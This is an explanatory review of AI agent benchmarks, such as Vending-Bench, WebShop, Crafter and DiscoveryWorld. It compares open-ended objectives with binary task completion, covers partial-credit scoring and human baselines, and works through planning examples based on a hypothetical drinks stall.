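# Open-ended objectives and binary task completion in agent planning benchmarks with human baselines

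## How agents are tested and compared with people

An AI agent is an AI model that acts in steps, observing the result of each action before choosing the next. Most current agents run on large language models, which are programs that read and produce text. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers and operate websites. To measure how well agents do this work, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks also include scores from people who attempted the same tasks.

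Some benchmarks record whether the agent completed each task. Others give the agent an open-ended objective, which is to make some quantity as large or small as possible, with no level that counts as finished. The usual example is a bank balance. The type of objective changes what the agent has to plan for, even though a balance can be turned into a yes-or-no result by checking whether it passed $1,000. It may also change how long a benchmark stays useful and what a comparison with people means.

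### A year in a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, requires an agent to run a vending machine in San Francisco for one simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, and moves the goods from a storage room to the machine once they arrive. Sales depend on the price, the day of the week, the season and the weather. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap the goods, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. The simulation ends after a year, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the money in the bank account at the end, not counting the value of unsold stock.

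The environment is everything that responds to the agent (suppliers, customers, weather, the bank account). It can also be real. In *Project Vend*, the AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month.

A language model cannot send an email or look up a past purchase on its own. It needs software, called a harness, that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest harness as a loop in which the model repeatedly calls tools based on the task and what has happened so far. In the original version of the shop, the model could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history in most experiments (a token is a word or part of one). The harness also gave it a scratchpad and two other stores for notes. If the model did not note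 a supplier's terms, they eventually dropped out of its view.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, write the loop down more exactly. At step $t$ the environment is in a state $e_t$: so many drinks in the machine, so many dollars in the bank, a delivery two days away. The agent does not see all of this. It gets a signal $x_t$, a draw from a distribution $\Omega(\cdot \mid e_t)$ that depends on the state. The harness turns the signal into something the model can read, adds the instructions and whatever history it has kept, and passes the whole to the model. The model proposes an action. The harness checks the proposal and, if the rules allow it, executes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state

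$$e_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t).$$

The function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state. In a deterministic environment, one state has probability 1, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a stochastic environment, the result is partly random. The shop is stochastic because Backlund and Petersson add random noise to each day's sales.

An agent's score depends partly on its harness, even though the environment and the success criterion are outside the harness. Anthropic's developer guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating a harness and a model together. Zhang and colleagues tested four general-purpose harnesses with several models on six benchmarks, recording about 52,000 attempts, including those for reference systems and stress tests. The ranking of the harnesses varied by model and benchmark.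 A leaderboard that lists only model names therefore leaves out part of what produced the scores. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare ignoring the harness's contribution to concluding that a person has become more intelligent when given a calculator.

A run is one complete attempt, from the starting state to the end of the episode. A full year in the shop takes an agent 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Runs differ even when nothing in the environment is random, because a model's output varies between attempts, so evaluators usually make several runs and have to decide how to combine the results. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on a task in 75% of runs will succeed in all of three independent runs about 42% of the time ($0.75^3$). It will succeed in at least one of the three about 98% of the time ($1 - 0.25^3$).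 The first figure matters to a developer who wants a reliable customer-service agent, and the second to one who needs a single working program and can discard the failures. For the shop, Andon Labs reports the average balance over five runs.

The horizon is the number of steps or simulated days over which a plan has to work. For tasks with an end point, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest number of effective actions that an optimal player would need. In the paper's example, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight actions, such as searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. The horizon is still eight if an agent takes fifty clicks. This definition doesn't fit the shop task well because no action completes it, so the horizon there is the length of the simulation, one year.

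Wang and colleagues point out that small error rates compound when each step depends on the one before, which is part of why long horizons are hard. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, it gets through eight steps about 92% of the time and a hundred about 37%. Few mistakes in the shop are fatal, so an agent that overpays for a crate of drinks has less money but can carry on. Its errors gradually lower the final balance, whereas a single error in a chain of dependent steps with a yes-or-no score can fail the whole task.

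### What planning means

Burnell and colleagues define planning as the ability to form sequences of future actions to achieve specific goals. They suggest picturing it as building a tree of possible decisions and pruning the bad branches.

One email from the original Vending-Bench shows this on a small scale. Late in a profitable run, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to a supplier to order 60 units of Red Bull at $1.95 each. It noted in the email that 46 units were left and that it was selling six or seven a day, with peaks of eight to ten at weekends. At that rate the stock would last about a week, and deliveries took a few days. The order's only effect that day was a $117 bill, but it made sense because the machine would otherwise run out of Red Bull some days later.

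Computer scientists studied planning long before language models existed, usually in a simpler form. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes the classical problem as finding a valid sequence of actions through a graph of states. The planner knows which state it is in and what each action will do. Non-classical planning drops those two assumptions, so the planner must reason about probabilities and its own beliefs about the state. The Red Bull order is a non-classical problem because the agent could only guess at next week's sales.

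The shop also differs from the classical picture because it has no goal state. A search for a route to a goal can stop when it finds one, but any plan that makes money for a shopkeeper might be worse than another that makes more. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark of vending operations, similarly distinguishes tests that end with a completed task, dialogue or transaction from the work of a seller, whose decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

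### Tasks, a scoring rule and something to compare with

A benchmark needs tasks, a rule for scoring them and something to compare the scores with. Some benchmarks use many short tasks, while others use a few long ones. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for programming agents, has several hundred reported problems from public software projects. The shop is a single task that each agent attempts several times.

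The scoring rule turns what happened in a run into a number. It normally uses the final state of the environment, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent passes a task if its repair makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that passed before. Scoring 1 for success and 0 for anything else is called binary completion. In the shop, the score is instead the bank balance.

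The point of comparison is easy to overlook while scores run from 0 to 100%, because a reader can make some sense of "80% of tasks" without one. A bank balance is harder to read. In September 2026 the leading agent on Andon Labs' leaderboard, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finished the year with an average of about $15,500. That is 31 times what it started with, which sounds like excellent business. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in the year. Against that figure the best agent earned about a quarter of what was there to earn. (The $63,000 is an estimate of what good play could achieve, which is weaker evidence than the scores of people who have actually played.)

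Agents can also be compared with baselines other than people. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, scored them on the cash left at the end, and compared them with a program that follows fixed rules. Only three of the models tested ended their best run with more than the $1 million they started with, and none matched the program. This comparison is sound and easy to repeat, but it doesn't show whether a human manager would have beaten the program.

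Researchers prefer human baselines for several reasons. If a person can complete a task, the task is possible, so a broken test doesn't explain an agent's failure. Human performance also gives readers who don't know the simulator a familiar scale. Finally, people are the only existing example of general intelligence against which to measure AI's progress towards it. For this last reason, Burnell and colleagues argue that human abilities are a key reference point. They propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and calculating what share of them the system outperforms. They would draw the sample from adults with at least an upper secondary education, in proportions that represent the population.

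In its simplest sense, a human baseline is the score of a stated group of people under stated conditions. For the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson had one person do the task for five hours through a chat interface, writing text and selecting tools as a model would, with no prior knowledge of the task. These conditions were close to the agents' own, but a different person might have done much better or much worse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a baseline, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a human score reflects a novice's first attempt or an expert's best.

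### A claim about existing benchmarks

Mini Amusement Parks (November 2025) presents a simulator in which agents and expert players run a theme park. The paper argues that most benchmarks with human baselines test binary task completion in deterministic environments, while people usually face objectives that are graded and noisy. If this is right, the usual comparisons between agents and people leave out much of what people do day to day.

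The claim about binary scoring has some support. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to test agents on fewer tasks, uses ten public agent benchmarks that cover programming, web browsing, customer dialogue and other work. The published results of all ten record whether each agent completed each task. Wang and colleagues also find that most agent benchmarks report success rates. This evidence is not conclusive, because the first study is about estimating success rates and so would naturally use benchmarks that report them, and neither work counts benchmarks with human baselines separately.

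Determinism and binary scoring are separate properties. In tests of customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer, so the agent can get different replies to the same sentence on different runs, yet the score may still be pass or fail. A puzzle scored by the number of moves has a graded score but involves no chance. The original Vending-Bench had an open-ended objective, random demand and a human baseline of one person nine months before the observation appeared. The word "most" allows for such exceptions, but they show that the observation combines properties that need separate treatment.

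The claim that people usually face open-ended objectives is plausible for shopkeepers and farmers, but less so for someone who has to pass a driving test or file a tax return by Friday. It is best treated as a hypothesis, and testing it requires answering three questions.

The difference between open-ended objectives and binary task completion could lie in the scoring rule alone, or in the planning that the agent has to do. Chance may add a separate difficulty that has little to do with either.

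As top scores approach the maximum, a benchmark stops separating strong agents from one another, which is called ceiling saturation. Anthropic reports that language models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in a single year. Binary scoring might be the cause of saturation, or the tasks might have become too easy, in which case a graded score on the same tasks would also have approached its maximum.

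A graded comparison might show that an agent earns a tenth of what a human player earns in the same simulator. Before drawing conclusions about the agent, readers would want to know who the player was, how many attempts the player had, and whether earnings are proportional to skill.

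## Binary completion, partial credit and open-ended objectives

Let $\tau$ be a finished run, including all the agent's observations and actions and the environment's final state. Most agent benchmarks score $\tau$ with one of four kinds of rule. Three of them give graded scores, but a graded score doesn't by itself make an objective open-ended.

### Four scoring rules

Binary completion starts from a set $A$ of acceptable outcomes and checks whether the run ended in one of them:

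$$S(\tau)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the outcome of }\tau\text{ is in }A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, use a rule of this form for TAE-Bench, a benchmark of 191 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Their set $A$ covers the answer, any files the agent had to produce, and anything it had to leave unchanged. Averaging $S$ over many tasks gives a success rate between 0 and 1, but each run contributes only a 0 or a 1, so a run that fails at the last step counts the same as one that fails at the first.

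Partial credit divides the task into $n$ checks and counts the $k$ checks that the run passed:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{k}{n}.$$

Some designers weight the checks differently, but the maximum score is always 1 and is known once the checks are listed.

A designer can also discount completion by what it cost. One simple form is

$$D(\tau)=S(\tau)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c_0}{c(\tau)}\right),$$

where $c(\tau)$ is the cost of the run in steps, tokens or money, and $c_0$ is a reference cost that earns full marks. Buying the headphones in the earlier example takes eight actions. With $c_0=8$, an agent that bought them in 16 actions would score 0.5, and one that needed 50 would score 0.16. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, uses an efficiency score of this general kind.

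Discounting success by token use can reverse a ranking. *HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) asked models to plan quests in a fantasy game and reported both their success rate and their success per token. Grok-4 completed 91.7% of the tasks and used about 15,500 tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4, run without extended reasoning, completed 17.2% and used about 1,600 tokens per task. Claude ranks higher per thousand tokens, with 10.9 percentage points to Grok's 5.9.

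Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting efficiency separately from success, so readers can decide how much extra steps matter. On one TAE-Bench task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both reached the right answer and scored 1 for success, but two of Sol's three steps produced new evidence, compared with two of DeepSeek's fifteen.

The fourth rule, for open-ended objectives, reports the quantity itself, written $J(\tau)$. Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, give players 50 days to run a theme park in the easy mode and 100 in the medium mode. The quantity to maximise is the park's value on the last day:

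$$J = \text{cash} + \text{resale value of rides and shops} + \text{a small credit for research}.$$

The rules name no park value at which the manager has succeeded.

### A test for open-ended objectives

Partial credit and a park's value are both graded scores. With partial credit, an agent that has passed all $n$ checks can't improve its score and may as well stop, but a park manager with time left can usually try for more. The two objectives differ in whether a better plan could always score higher and whether the agent knows when it can stop.

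In any simulation with limited time, a player can earn only so much, so park value has a maximum. But nobody knows what that maximum is, and a manager who reached it could not tell. It is therefore more useful to call an objective open-ended when it has no finishing level, meaning a known value that some run can reach and no run can exceed.

An open-ended objective has no finishing level even when scores are reported as percentages. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues divide each park's value by the value that expert players reached, so 100% means parity with those players, and a better park would score above 100%. Similarly, an agent that reached the $63,000 estimated for a strong strategy in the vending shop could keep selling drinks.

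An objective with a cost discount may or may not be open-ended. The formula for $D$ has a finishing level, since an agent gains nothing by reducing its cost below $c_0$. If the score instead keeps rising as the cost falls, and nobody knows the lowest possible cost, the objective is open-ended even though the task has a clear end. Programming puzzles in which players look for ever shorter or faster solutions, like those behind TIS-100 Bench, can take this form.

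### Checklists and achievement lists

The easiest of the disputed cases are benchmarks that score an agent against a fixed list. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, collected nine kinds of task, including household chores, text adventures and web browsing, and gave each a progress rate. For a task with $K$ subgoals $g_1,\dots,g_K$, the progress rate after step $t$ is

$$r_t=\max_{0\le i\le t}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i,g_k),$$

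where $f(s_i,g_k)$ is 1 if the state at step $i$ matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if it doesn't. One household task is to put a clean egg in a microwave. Its four subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, wash it in the sink and put it in the microwave, so an agent that opens the right fridge moves from 0 to 0.25. Because of the maximum in the formula, an agent keeps the credit for its best moment even if it later undoes its work. Where the goal is something like a finished spreadsheet, Ma and colleagues measure how closely the current state resembles the goal, again from 0 to 1.

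AgentBoard's progress rate reaches 1 when a task is complete, so its objectives are not open-ended. The progress rate does separate weak agents whose success rates are close. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b completed 2.1% and 3.9% of tasks, while their average progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Ma and colleagues report no scores for human players and used people only as judges. Four of the researchers rated the progress of 60 runs on each of eight kinds of task, and their ratings correlated with the calculated progress rates at above 0.95 for every kind.

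A benchmark can lose its partial credit without any change to its tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard*, an online record of the benchmark's results, lists 867 items and stores each outcome as 1 or 0. The tasks, such as putting an egg in the microwave, are the same, but the evaluator records less of each run than partial credit requires.

HeroBench likewise pairs a success score with a progress score. A typical task is to defeat a particular monster, and the model must work out which equipment will win the fight, which materials that equipment requires, and where to gather and craft them. The progress score gives credit for useful intermediate actions such as gathering and crafting. A narrow win counts as much as an easy one, so the task has a finishing level. Partial credit was less informative among the strong models than among the weak ones. Grok-4 and GPT-5 differed by about eight percentage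 points in success (91.7% and 83.9%) but had almost the same progress score (95.3 and 95.0). Anokhin and colleagues give no human score.

Crafter is harder to classify because its goal sounds as open-ended as "earn as much money as possible", but its score has a maximum. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced it as a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which the player gathers food and water, fights monsters and builds tools. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes the goal as unlocking as many achievements as possible from a list of 22. An agent gets one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in a game and nothing for repeating it. Small rewards and penalties for health change the total only in the first decimal place, and Hafner gives the highest achievable reward as 22.

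Crafter's headline score combines results from many games. If $s_i$ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocked achievement $i$, the score is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1.$$

The logarithm gives most weight to rare achievements. An agent that goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of games adds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ to the sum, while raising the rate for collecting wood from 90% to 95% adds only about 0.05. The maximum score is 100, which requires unlocking everything in every game, so an agent can unlock everything in one game and still score well below 100.

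In 2021 Hafner recorded 100 games by five human experts, who had the instructions and several hours of practice. They scored 50.5% and unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of the games. The best trained agent scored 10.0%. Agents have since outperformed these players. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (2025) reports an agent that earned more reward than human experts on Craftax-classic, a faster version of the game. In *CrafterDojo* (2025), a trained agent had higher success rates than a human expert across all 22 achievements.

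### When the agent can't tell whether it has finished

An agent may be unable to see that it has reached a task's finishing level. Benchmarks differ a good deal in how much they show the agent about this.

*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated world with 120 scientific tasks, such as dating ancient objects or tuning a reactor. At every step, the agent's observation includes whether the task is complete. HeroBench gives no feedback during the task, because the model must submit its whole plan at once. However, combat involves no chance, so a careful model can calculate before submitting whether its hero will win.

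WebShop hides part of the answer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a shopping site with 1.18 million real products and asked agents to buy something that fits a description. The reward is

$$r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+\text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes requested}+\text{options requested}+1},$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ is lower if the agent buys the wrong sort of product. One customer wants black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have soft soles and cost less than $90. That makes two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. Sneakers that meet every condition except the colour earn 3/4. A pair at $40 earns no more than a pair at $89, because the price only has to be within the limit. The maximum is 1, and Yao and colleagues count a purchase as a success only if it earns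 exactly that.

The agent can't see the list of attributes that the scoring program uses, and it receives its reward only after it buys something. It has to judge from the product page whether to buy or keep looking. The objective has a finishing level, so it isn't open-ended by the definition above. The decision still resembles one in an open-ended task, since the agent must weigh a good product it has found against a possibly better one. Human experts took 11.3 steps per purchase on average, compared with 4.5 for the agent with the highest average reward.

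Reward and success can also move in opposite directions, as they did for that agent. It was first trained to imitate human shoppers, then trained further to increase its reward. The further training raised its average reward from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100 but slightly lowered its success rate, which counts only exact matches, from 29.1% to 28.7%. After it, the agent looked at fewer products and was better at matching attributes, product types and prices, but worse at choosing options such as size and colour.

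An agent may also complete a task but fail to signal that it has finished. Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b often left out the "finish" action on AgentBoard's tool-using tasks. Across the benchmark, it had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (30.0% against 25.8%) but a lower success rate (7.6% against 10.0%). The success rate therefore partly measured whether the agent stopped correctly.

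### Human scores under different rules

The scoring rule also affects how large the gap between agents and people appears. WebShop's human experts in 2022 were the best seven of thirteen trained crowd workers. They averaged 82.1 out of 100 in reward and succeeded on 59.6% of purchases, while average workers succeeded on 50%. The agent with the highest reward reached 76% of the experts' reward but succeeded less than half as often.

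DiscoveryWorld, which gives each run three scores, shows a similar pattern. The first score is binary completion. The second is a process score for useful steps, and one reactor task allots 25 points for actions such as examining each crystal with the right instrument. The third is a knowledge score for whether the agent worked out the explanation, for instance that a crystal's frequency is 96 times its density reading plus 102. Jansen and colleagues recruited 11 people with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science for the two harder levels. In 2024 these scientists averaged 66% on completion, 0.79 on process and 55% on knowledge.

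The best agent at the time, based on GPT-4o, completed 18% of tasks at each of the same two levels, with a process score of 0.63. The scientists' completion rate was more than three times as high, but their process score was only about a quarter higher. The comparison is approximate because the scientists played one version of each task and the agents played five. The gap is narrower on the process score because it gives credit for routine work that both groups could do. Which measure is more useful depends on whether a half-finished investigation is worth anything to the person who asked for it.

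The knowledge score distinguishes people who discovered the rule behind a task from those who completed the task without discovering it. Jansen and colleagues observed that people who got stuck sometimes completed the task by trying every possible crystal frequency until one worked.

### NetHack and the choice of objective

NetHack is a game in which the player explores randomly generated dungeons full of monsters and items. The player wins by retrieving an amulet from the depths and offering it to a god. The game also keeps a running score for things like killing monsters and going deeper. Winning is a binary objective for an agent, but maximising the score is open-ended because an agent can win without earning the most points possible.

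Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues name the NetHack Learning Environment, the version of NetHack built for AI research, as an exception among survival games because it uses the score, and the test gives the same result. NetHack also shows that it makes little sense to ask whether an environment is open-ended, because the same dungeon, monsters and available actions can be used with either kind of objective, depending on what the agent is told to do.

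### A published classification

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues compare nine benchmarks that report human performance, including their own. The following table gives three of the properties they record.

| Benchmark | Open-ended objective | Long-horizon planning | Stochastic transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | No | No |
| AutumnBench | No | Partly | Yes |
| Crafter | No | Yes | No |
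| DiscoveryWorld | No | Yes | No |
| WebShop | No | Yes | No |
| WebArena | No | Yes | No |
| OSWorld | No | Yes | No |
| Vending-Bench | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mini Amusement Parks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The test gives the same result as the first column for Crafter, DiscoveryWorld and WebShop, which all have a known maximum, and for Vending-Bench and Mini Amusement Parks, which do not. The table therefore supports the claim that open-ended objectives are rare among benchmarks with human baselines, at least within this selection.

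It gives less support to the broader claim that most such benchmarks test binary completion under deterministic dynamics. WebShop, Crafter and DiscoveryWorld all publish graded scores for people as well as agents. Elsewhere in the paper, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call such tasks "satisfaction-based", which is a better description because an agent can meet some or all of the requirements.

The entry for Crafter's transitions also looks wrong. Hafner describes cows that move randomly and creatures that start in random places, and *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) lists stochastic transitions among the game's features. The sources may disagree because a single starting number, called a seed, fixes all of Crafter's randomness. Someone who knows the seed can replay a game exactly, even though the cows' movements are unpredictable to a player who doesn't know it.

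The paper has two smaller problems outside the table. It groups HeroBench with benchmarks that have human baselines, although HeroBench has no human score. It also discusses ScienceWorld, a set of simple science tasks, under the heading of open-ended objectives, even though a typical task, turning a liquid into a solid, ends once the agent has frozen some water.

### Other meanings of "open-ended" and "open-world"

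Researchers also use "open-ended" for agents that choose their own goals. Crafter has a separate track for such agents, in which they receive no reward from the game and have to learn from something like curiosity. One of them, Plan2Explore, sought out situations where it expected to learn most. Hafner still scored it on the 22 achievements, and it reached 2.1%, slightly above the 1.6% for random actions. An open-ended objective, as defined here, is given to the agent. For example, an agent told to maximise a shop's bank balance can choose what to sell, but it is still judged by the balance.

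"Open-ended" can also describe a task that leaves the method open. Jansen and colleagues label one DiscoveryWorld theme "open-ended discovery". The agent must find out why colonists on another planet sometimes fall ill after eating local food, and then prevent it. Nobody tells the agent how to investigate, but the task is complete once the colonists stop falling ill.

"Open-world evaluation" has a different meaning. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues use the term for long trials, in real settings, of one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent gets stuck, and evaluators mainly read logs of what it did instead of computing an average score. Kapoor and colleagues treat these as loose criteria, and some of their examples take place in closed test environments.

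In one open-world evaluation, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after two errors, one of which required a person to intervene. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on developing and submitting the app and most of the rest on checking its status. The task had a clear end point, which the agent reached when the app appeared in the store. Vending-Bench instead sets an open-ended objective in a simulation, and a program scores the result. Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, combined a real setting with the aim of making a profit.

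Kapoor and colleagues argue that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to optimise their models for. This criticism also applies to open-ended objectives, because a simulated bank balance is as precise as a pass mark, and a developer could train a model on thousands of simulated shops.

### What a passing score can hide

A pass means that a run met the stated condition, but two passing runs may still differ greatly in quality. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, measured this for software in its *Research Update*, published in August 2025. It took 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests the developers had written for their solutions.

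The agent's code passed all of those tests in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could accept without substantial further work. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four acceptable, and at least 15 minutes for any of them.

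These results show that unfinished work can get full marks from automated tests. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point about SWE-bench, saying that project maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass. The results don't show how often current agents' code would be acceptable, because the agent was basic and its model is now far from the strongest available. The sample is also only four passing submissions, the repair times are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, and both projects have unusually strict standards for testing and documentation.

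The study is weaker evidence for open-ended objectives than it may seem. METR reviewed submissions against a checklist of five possible faults and counted a submission with none of them as complete. Repair time is a graded measure, but a submission that needs zero minutes of repair is finished. A stricter binary test or a longer list of checks could have caught most of what the original tests missed, without asking the agent to maximise anything.

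## How the planning problem changes with the objective and with chance

Planning researchers distinguish finding any plan that works from finding the best one. In satisficing planning, the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state, which is any state that meets the stated condition. In optimal planning, each action also has a cost, such as a minute or a dollar, and the planner looks for the sequence that reaches a goal state at the lowest total cost. An agent that takes fifty clicks to buy the headphones in the earlier example has solved the satisficing problem, but if every action has the same cost, it must buy them in eight actions to solve the optimal planning problem. Optimal planning is usually much harder because the planner must also show that no working plan has a lower total cost.

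Both kinds of planning need a goal state, and the vending shop has none. Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the transition function $T$ and a reward $r(e_t,a_t)$, a number attached to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the environment got there. The agent tries to make the expected cumulative reward over the horizon $H$ as large as possible:

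$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(e_t,a_t)\right].$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever is random. If the reward for each day in the shop is that day's change in the bank balance, the rewards add up to the change over the year.

A goal fits the same formula. *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, gives a reward of 1 at the final step if the agent achieved the goal and 0 otherwise. Every plan that reaches the goal therefore gets the same maximum reward. When the objective is a bank balance, such ties are much rarer, so the planner has to compare plans that all work.

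### A stall with ten days

Suppose a drinks stall runs for 10 days, starting with no cash and one machine that earns $10 a day. Each additional machine costs $30, earns the same amount, and has no resale value. The manager can buy machines at the end of any day, and they start earning the next morning. The table shows the cash left each evening, after any purchases, under four plans.

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
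|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Buy once, as early as possible | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Expand, then stop | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 90 | 130 | 170 |
| Expand and keep buying through day 9 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 110 |

If the goal is to reach $50, all four plans score 1, so a satisficing planner can stop at the first one it finds, which is probably never buying. An optimal planner that minimizes the number of days to $50 will also choose never buying, because that plan gets there on day 5, while buying once takes until day 6 and the $170 plan until day 7. Ranking these three plans by speed reverses their ranking by final cash.

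If the manager instead wants as much cash as possible on day 10, it has to give up cash now for income later. The $170 plan looks poor for most of the run. On the evening of day 6, a manager following it has $10, while one who never bought anything has $60. If the stall closed that evening, never buying would be the better plan, so the manager needs to know when the run ends before it can judge a purchase.

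Timing matters because each machine earns only until the stall closes. A machine bought at the end of day $d$ adds

$$10(10-d)-30 = 70-10d$$

dollars to the final balance. The $170 plan buys on days 3, 5 and 6, which are the earliest evenings on which the manager can afford each machine. Those purchases add $40, $20 and $10 to the $100 from the original machine.

The same formula shows when to stop buying machines. A machine bought on day 7 exactly repays its cost, and any later purchase loses money. A manager who keeps buying through day 9 ends with nine worthless machines and $110, only $10 more than if it had never bought any. Scoring by the $50 goal would not detect this mistake.

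(The stall is small enough to solve by hand, so $170 is a known maximum and, strictly, a finishing level.)

The right time to stop buying stock also depends on what the evaluator counts at the end. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson scored agents on net worth, which included unsold stock at its wholesale price, so an agent could order a crate of drinks near the end without lowering its score. In the run with the highest net worth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept adding to its storage and finished with no more cash than the $500 it started with. In the second version, Andon Labs counts only the money balance, so the agent has to run down its stock before the end of the year or lose what it spent on any left over.

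### When the takings are random

Now suppose that on a random half of the days every machine takes in $20, and on the other days none takes in anything. The average is still $10 per machine per day, and the formula for the value of a purchase still holds on average.

The $170 plan was a fixed plan, meaning that its purchases on days 3, 5 and 6 were chosen in advance. It always works when takings are steady. With random takings, the manager has the $30 for the first purchase on day 3 in only half of all runs, and can complete the plan in about 30% of them. If it skips the purchases it can't afford, it ends with $141 on average.

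A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. One policy for the stall is to buy as many machines as the cash allows every evening up to day 6, which earns $166 on average. After two good days, a manager following this policy buys on day 2, while one following the list waits another day with $40 in hand. After a bad start, the manager following the policy buys as soon as there is enough cash, even if that is on day 4, when the list has no purchase.

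In a deterministic environment that the agent fully understands, a policy has no advantage over a fixed plan, because it produces one sequence of actions that the agent could have written down beforehand. The random stall, however, has 1,024 possible sequences of good and bad days, and the best response differs among them. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy more generally as a function from everything the agent has observed so far to a probability for each possible action, which covers agents that can't see the full state.

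An agent with a sensible plan can still fail if it doesn't respond to the results of its actions. Wang and colleagues describe a simulated robot whose gripper fails at random and drops a block. The agent doesn't look again, so it carries on with steps that assume the robot is holding the block. A list of actions that succeeded once can also fail when replayed. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues repeated identical action sequences in their theme park to measure how much results varied, they had to discard runs in which an action was no longer valid.

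### Telling a trend from luck

The manager of the random stall knew the odds, but most real managers have to estimate them from the same takings they live on.

Suppose some locations are poor: each day there has only a one-in-five chance of being good, so a machine takes in $4 a day on average. A manager with one machine has had two good days out of six and holds $40. Another machine bought that evening would, on average, add $10 to the final balance at an ordinary location but reduce it by $14 at a poor one. The chance of exactly two good days in six is 23% at an ordinary location and 25% at a poor one, so after more than half of its time, the manager has learned almost nothing about which kind of location it is in.

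The decision then depends on how common the manager believed poor locations were at the start. If half of all locations are poor, buying loses about $2 on average. If only one in ten is poor, it gains between $7 and $8. An agent will stop investing too early if it treats every bad day as a sign of a poor location, but if it attributes every bad day to luck, it will keep spending money it can't recover at a poor one.

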